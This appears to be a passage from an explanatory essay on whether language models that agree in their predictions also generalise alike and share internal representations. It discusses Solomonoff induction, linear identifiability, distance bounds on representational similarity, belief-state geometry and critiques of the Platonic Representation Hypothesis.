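Most new prompts combine familiar parts. Probably nobody has written "The otter slept on the harpsichord because", but its words and grammar are common. Two models that handle those parts the same way should continue the sentence similarly, even if their training data contained nothing like it.

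Suppose that both models' predictions depend only on a summary of the context, such as its topic, grammar and last few words. The TV between them is then the same in all contexts with the same summary, including contexts that D never produces. The C·ε bound now requires only that no summary is more than C times as common in use as in training. Even if every prompt were new, C could still be only 2, and the average TV would then be at most 0.43 at an excess loss of 0.05.

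Some of the BERT copies relied mainly on which words the two sentences shared, while others also used syntax. The two methods usually give the same label on MNLI, but HANS contains many examples where they give different labels. Sentence pairs with shared words but reversed roles were too rare in training to force the copies to agree on them.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested whether small transformers could combine skills learned separately. The models learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits while also training on simpler versions of addition with up to 32 digits. Some could then do full addition on 17 to 32 digits, but accuracy at these lengths varied widely among the five seeds, which differed only in their starting weights, and fluctuated during training. Accuracy at 1 to 16 digits was stable.

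Another reason to expect agreement is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when several fit the data. Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that even networks with random weights have this tendency. In the language of a's and b's, Mészáros and colleagues found that a transformer learned to put a's before b's first, and to balance their numbers only later. After impossible prompts, the four architectures that learned the language all kept a's before b's in every completion, but they differed in how often they balanced the letters. On this evidence, networks may extend a simple rule in the same way and still differ on a harder one.

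Low loss cannot be what makes a model extend a rule sensibly, because the model that Reizinger and colleagues trained with poisoned examples had the same test loss as the others. Simplicity also does not always favor a single rule. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the grammatical and word-order rules were close enough in simplicity that models trained with different seeds learned different ones.

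Mészáros and colleagues show that the problem remains even for an ideal learner. Their learner gives every explanation of the training data that a computer could express a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the explanation's shortest program, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose two explanations make identical predictions for everything D produces, and their shortest programs are 100 and 103 bits long. The shorter one starts with eight times the weight. Since both predict the data equally well, the ratio stays at eight to one however much data arrives.

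Suppose that after some impossible prompt the shorter explanation predicts *a* and the longer one predicts *b*, both with certainty. If no other explanation has much weight, the learner assigns probability 8/9 to *a*. A second learner might measure length in another programming language, in which the explanation that predicts *b* is three bits shorter. It would assign only 1/9 to *a*. The total variation distance between the two learners' predictions is then 0.78, and no amount of training text will reduce it. The learners would need nearly the same measure of simplicity, as well as the same data, to agree.

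### What theory guarantees about prediction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal that this learner adapts. His predictor, M, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence by combining every program that could have produced the symbols so far, with more weight on shorter programs. No computer can calculate M exactly, but mathematicians can prove what it would do. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the main result for a sequence that comes from a computable distribution μ:

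expected sum over all steps of Σ (M(x | history) − μ(x | history))² ≤ K(μ) log 2 + a constant

The inner sum covers all possible next symbols x, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If K(μ) is 1,000, the squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to at most 693 on average, plus the constant, so the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. Two versions of M that use different programming languages will both approach μ, and therefore each other.

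The guarantee applies to histories that μ produces. Hutter calls the symbol that actually comes next "on-sequence" and the alternatives at that step "off-sequence". The theorem covers both, but only after the observed history. It does not cover counterfactual histories, in which earlier symbols were different.

For example, suppose μ always produces 1. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says that a predictor converges on such a sequence if its probabilities for the correct next bits approach 1, and M does. But M's predictions after a thousand 1's followed by a 0, a history μ never produces, depend on the programming language. If the sequence did contain that 0 and then followed some computable pattern, M would learn the pattern from the symbols that came next. A language model with fixed weights, however, can respond to a strange prompt only in ways it has already learned.

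Two predictors can assign similar probabilities to whole sequences and still differ in their predictions for the next symbol. Hutter studies a simpler predictor than M that uses only the shortest program, whereas M combines them all. By the standards of this field, the two give whole sequences nearly the same probabilities, but when the data is noisy, the simpler predictor's next-symbol predictions can fail to approach the true ones. When the data is deterministic, they do converge, but Hutter could prove rapid convergence only for the symbol that occurs, and convergence can be slow for the other symbols.

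M can also predict poorly along the observed sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that M's total error is small, but its predictions are occasionally poor at steps whose position has a short description. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007), Hutter and Andrej Muchnik construct a version of M that fails to converge on a particular sequence, even though the sequence passes every computable test for being typical of μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites related results by Tor Lattimore and Hutter.

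All such sequences together have probability zero, so someone who only predicts data from μ can ignore them. But users of a language model choose their own prompts and can choose ones with zero probability under D.

A similar gap appears when a learner's own choices determine what it observes. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that an agent can learn to predict the results of the policy it follows without learning the results of any other policy. For example, two commuters who always take the same road can both learn its delays exactly and still disagree completely about a road that neither has tried.

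## Do models that agree in output also agree inside?

The fine-tuned BERT copies agreed on most ordinary sentence pairs even though some had learned different rules, so models can agree in output while computing their predictions differently. Such models may disagree on prompts unlike the training data, and what researchers learn about the workings of one may not apply to another.

Researchers compare models' representations, the lists of numbers (vectors) that a network computes from each context. Comparing the weights directly does not help, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*).

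### When the outputs are identical

The last step of a language model uses one vector for the context, f(c), and one for each token in the vocabulary, g(x). A token's logit is the inner product f(c)·g(x), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the token vectors are (1, 0) for "sofa", (0, 1) for "mat" and (0, 0) for "roof". After "The cat slept on the", a context vector of (0.92, 0.41) gives logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which become the true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A second model could double the first entry of every token vector and halve the first entry of every context vector. It would still have the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities, in every context.

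Roeder and colleagues prove that, under a condition they call diversity, two models with identical probabilities can differ only in this kind of way. An invertible linear map, which can stretch, rotate or shear the space, turns one model's context vectors into the other's. The proof starts from the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities:

log[ p(x | c) / p(y | c) ] = f(c) · ( g(x) − g(y) )

The left side is the same for both models, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation connecting the two models' context vectors. If the vectors have M entries, M suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for one model's vector in terms of the other's. The solution depends only on the token vectors, so the same linear map works for every context.

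The diversity condition requires the differences between token vectors to span the whole space of context vectors. If all the token vectors lay in one plane of a three-dimensional space, moving a context vector at right angles to that plane would change no logit, so two models could differ in that direction without differing in output. Meeting the condition takes more tokens than each vector has entries. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 entries per vector in its smallest version.

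A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. A linear map preserves anything that a linear probe can detect, so if a probe works on one model, a probe with adjusted weights works equally well on the other. However, the map can change the distances and angles between vectors.

The theorem applies only to the last vector before the logits, and only to models whose vectors have the same number of entries. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of one model's entries that correlate best with weighted sums of the other's. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map connects the two models and 0 if they are unrelated. Correlations between models were much stronger at the last layer than at three earlier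 layers. This fits the theory, but the test is loose because the four models differ in vector size and output. In a separate experiment on image patches, similarity between models increased with more training data and with wider networks.

### When the outputs are only close

Trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models of this form can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their context vectors close together.

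Their construction is easiest to picture with two-entry vectors:

1. Arrange the token vectors around a circle, like the numbers on a clock, all with the same length ρ. Point each context vector towards its most likely token.
2. For the second model, shuffle the token vectors, so that each token takes over another's place on the clock.
3. Move each context vector along with its most likely token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's vector.
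4. Increase ρ in both models.

Both models give the top token a similar probability but differ on which tokens are next most likely, because each token has different neighbours on the clock in the two models. As ρ grows, nearly all the probability shifts to the top token. With six evenly spaced tokens, context vectors of length 1 and ρ = 18, the top token has a probability of 0.9998 and each of its neighbours about 0.0001, so the difference in neighbours adds very little to the KL divergence.

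The context vectors, meanwhile, do not move. An invertible linear map can stretch or flip the clock, but it keeps the numbers in the same order or exactly reverses them, so it cannot undo a general shuffle. When Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs and raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the context vectors never exceeded 0.001.

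A corollary is that two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent, if each input in the dataset has only one label. Text with real entropy does not meet this condition. A model that gave "sofa" a probability of 0.9998 after "The cat slept on the" would have a high loss, because "mat" and "roof" are also common.

Even when the next token has real entropy, the likely tokens only partly determine the context vector. Three likely tokens give two log ratios, which fix two combinations of the vector's entries. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, so the rest of it depends on tokens that are unlikely in that context. Nielsen and colleagues trace the problem to these unlikely tokens and note that only a few next tokens are plausible in many contexts.

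They also looked for the effect in ordinary training, using a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and represents them as two-entry vectors. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Models with nearly equal losses can therefore differ inside. This pair doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can also differ inside, because the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1 nats. Two entries also leave little room for ten classes, so larger vectors may behave differently.

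### A stricter distance

Models with close outputs also have close representations when closeness between outputs is measured by what Nielsen and colleagues call the log-likelihood variance distance. Its main part uses the log-probability that each model gives a token in each context, divided by a scale factor that reflects how much that model's log ratio between the token and a reference token varies. It then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across contexts. The calculation covers every token but one, and the distance is at least as large as the largest result.

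This gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 10^−6 and another gives it 10^−12. The difference hardly affects the loss or the TV, but the log-probabilities are 13.8 apart. Since context vectors determine log ratios, that gap of 13.8 must appear somewhere in the vectors.

If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. For two-entry vectors, this bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With 768 entries, ε would have to be below 0.00065.

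Real networks may be more alike inside than the bound guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks, with 20 seeds per setting, to label points in a plane by their direction from the centre. They kept only the models with over 90% accuracy. With six labels, that left 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest. As the width rose from 16 to 256, the distance between models shrank and varied less, and their representations became more similar.

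Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. They shift each model's logits to average zero in every context, add up the squared differences over all tokens, and average over contexts. A small logit distance implies strongly correlated representations, provided the logits vary enough in every direction. KL divergence can limit this distance only if both models give every token at least some probability τ:

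(logit distance)² ≤ ( 4 (log τ)² / τ ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The bound is informative only when the KL divergence is around τ or smaller. Low loss does not guarantee that the KL divergence between two models is that small, or even finite.

The follow-up also compares the two distances as training targets in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. The table shows results for computer-generated pictures of birds in 33 classes. Each bird had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. A linear probe tested whether this attribute could be read from the model's representations.

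| Model | Correct class | Correct attribute, by linear probe | Average correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would find the attribute 3% of the time, so the first student had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes, even though it classified birds as well as its teacher. However, the students trained on logits had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise that divergence. Part of the difference between the students may therefore come from how well they train on each target. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, and they warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be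 mostly noise.

### What a perfect predictor has to remember

These results leave open how models arrange the information they store. The case that they store the same information is stronger, because a perfect predictor must keep any information about the past that affects the future.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate belief states with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A reader who joins partway through does not know which of the three positions comes next. The reader's belief state is the probability of each position, given the bits seen so far.

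After "01", the next bit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the 0 could be the random bit, which is followed by 0, or the fixed 0, which is followed by 1. If the next bit is 0 in both cases, the sequences become "010", which must be followed by 0, and "100", which must be followed by 1. A reader who had treated "01" and "10" as the same could not tell which bit comes next.

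In general, if two pasts imply different probabilities for the whole future, some continuation will lead to different next-token probabilities. A perfect recurrent network must therefore keep the two pasts distinct in its memory. This is less obvious for a transformer, because it can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues conjecture that the information must still be present somewhere across its layers.

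The researchers tested this on two artificial sources. The first has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Linear regression recovered that fractal from the 64-entry vectors in the transformer's last layer. The fit also worked on inputs left out of the regression. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression's output collapsed to a single point. The match improved during training as the loss fell.

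The second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the belief states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

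The equation for log ratios explains why the last layer of a language model may lose information that matters only for later tokens. Under the diversity condition, the next-token probabilities determine the final context vector, so two contexts with the same probabilities must have the same vector. The model therefore has to store the information for later tokens elsewhere.

Optimal prediction determines what information a model must represent, but not how the model arranges it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Low loss therefore doesn't require the linear layout found in their trained models, which is a result of training.

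The experiments used sources with at most five hidden states. Belief states for natural language would need far more dimensions than a model has, so a model would have to compress any it represents, and two models could compress them differently. A model can also reach near-optimal loss while discarding distinctions that rarely affect prediction.

### How much similarity comes from the measure?

Huh and colleagues propose that representations are converging, based largely on measured similarity between vision and language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

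One cause is width. Two unrelated sets of random vectors still score as somewhat similar on measures of overall geometry, and they score higher when the vectors have many entries relative to the number of inputs. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

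To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the images and recompute the final score, including the search for the best layers. They repeat this many times and count only the similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If that percentile is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the models' similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall geometry. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs are close together, but not on how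 far apart inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

An article from the university EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), says that AI systems do not converge toward a single universal representation in the way many researchers had imagined. The paper makes the weaker claim that it found little evidence of global convergence. According to Brbić, the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis responded constructively.

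Neighbour overlap can depend on how many neighbours are counted. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap between vision and language models fell sharply on larger sets of inputs when the number of neighbours stayed fixed, but was stable when that number grew in proportion to the set. This suggests that the models agree more about broad groups than about the closest matches within them.

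None of these comparisons tests whether similar outputs produce similar representations, because vision and language models have different outputs. Even identical outputs would not guarantee shared neighbours. Suppose a model represents three contexts as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. Tripling the first entry of every context vector and dividing the first entry of every token vector by three gives another model with the same probabilities, but now the third context is nearest to the first. If trained language models do share neighbours, something besides their outputs must be responsible, such as how early training shapes the networks.
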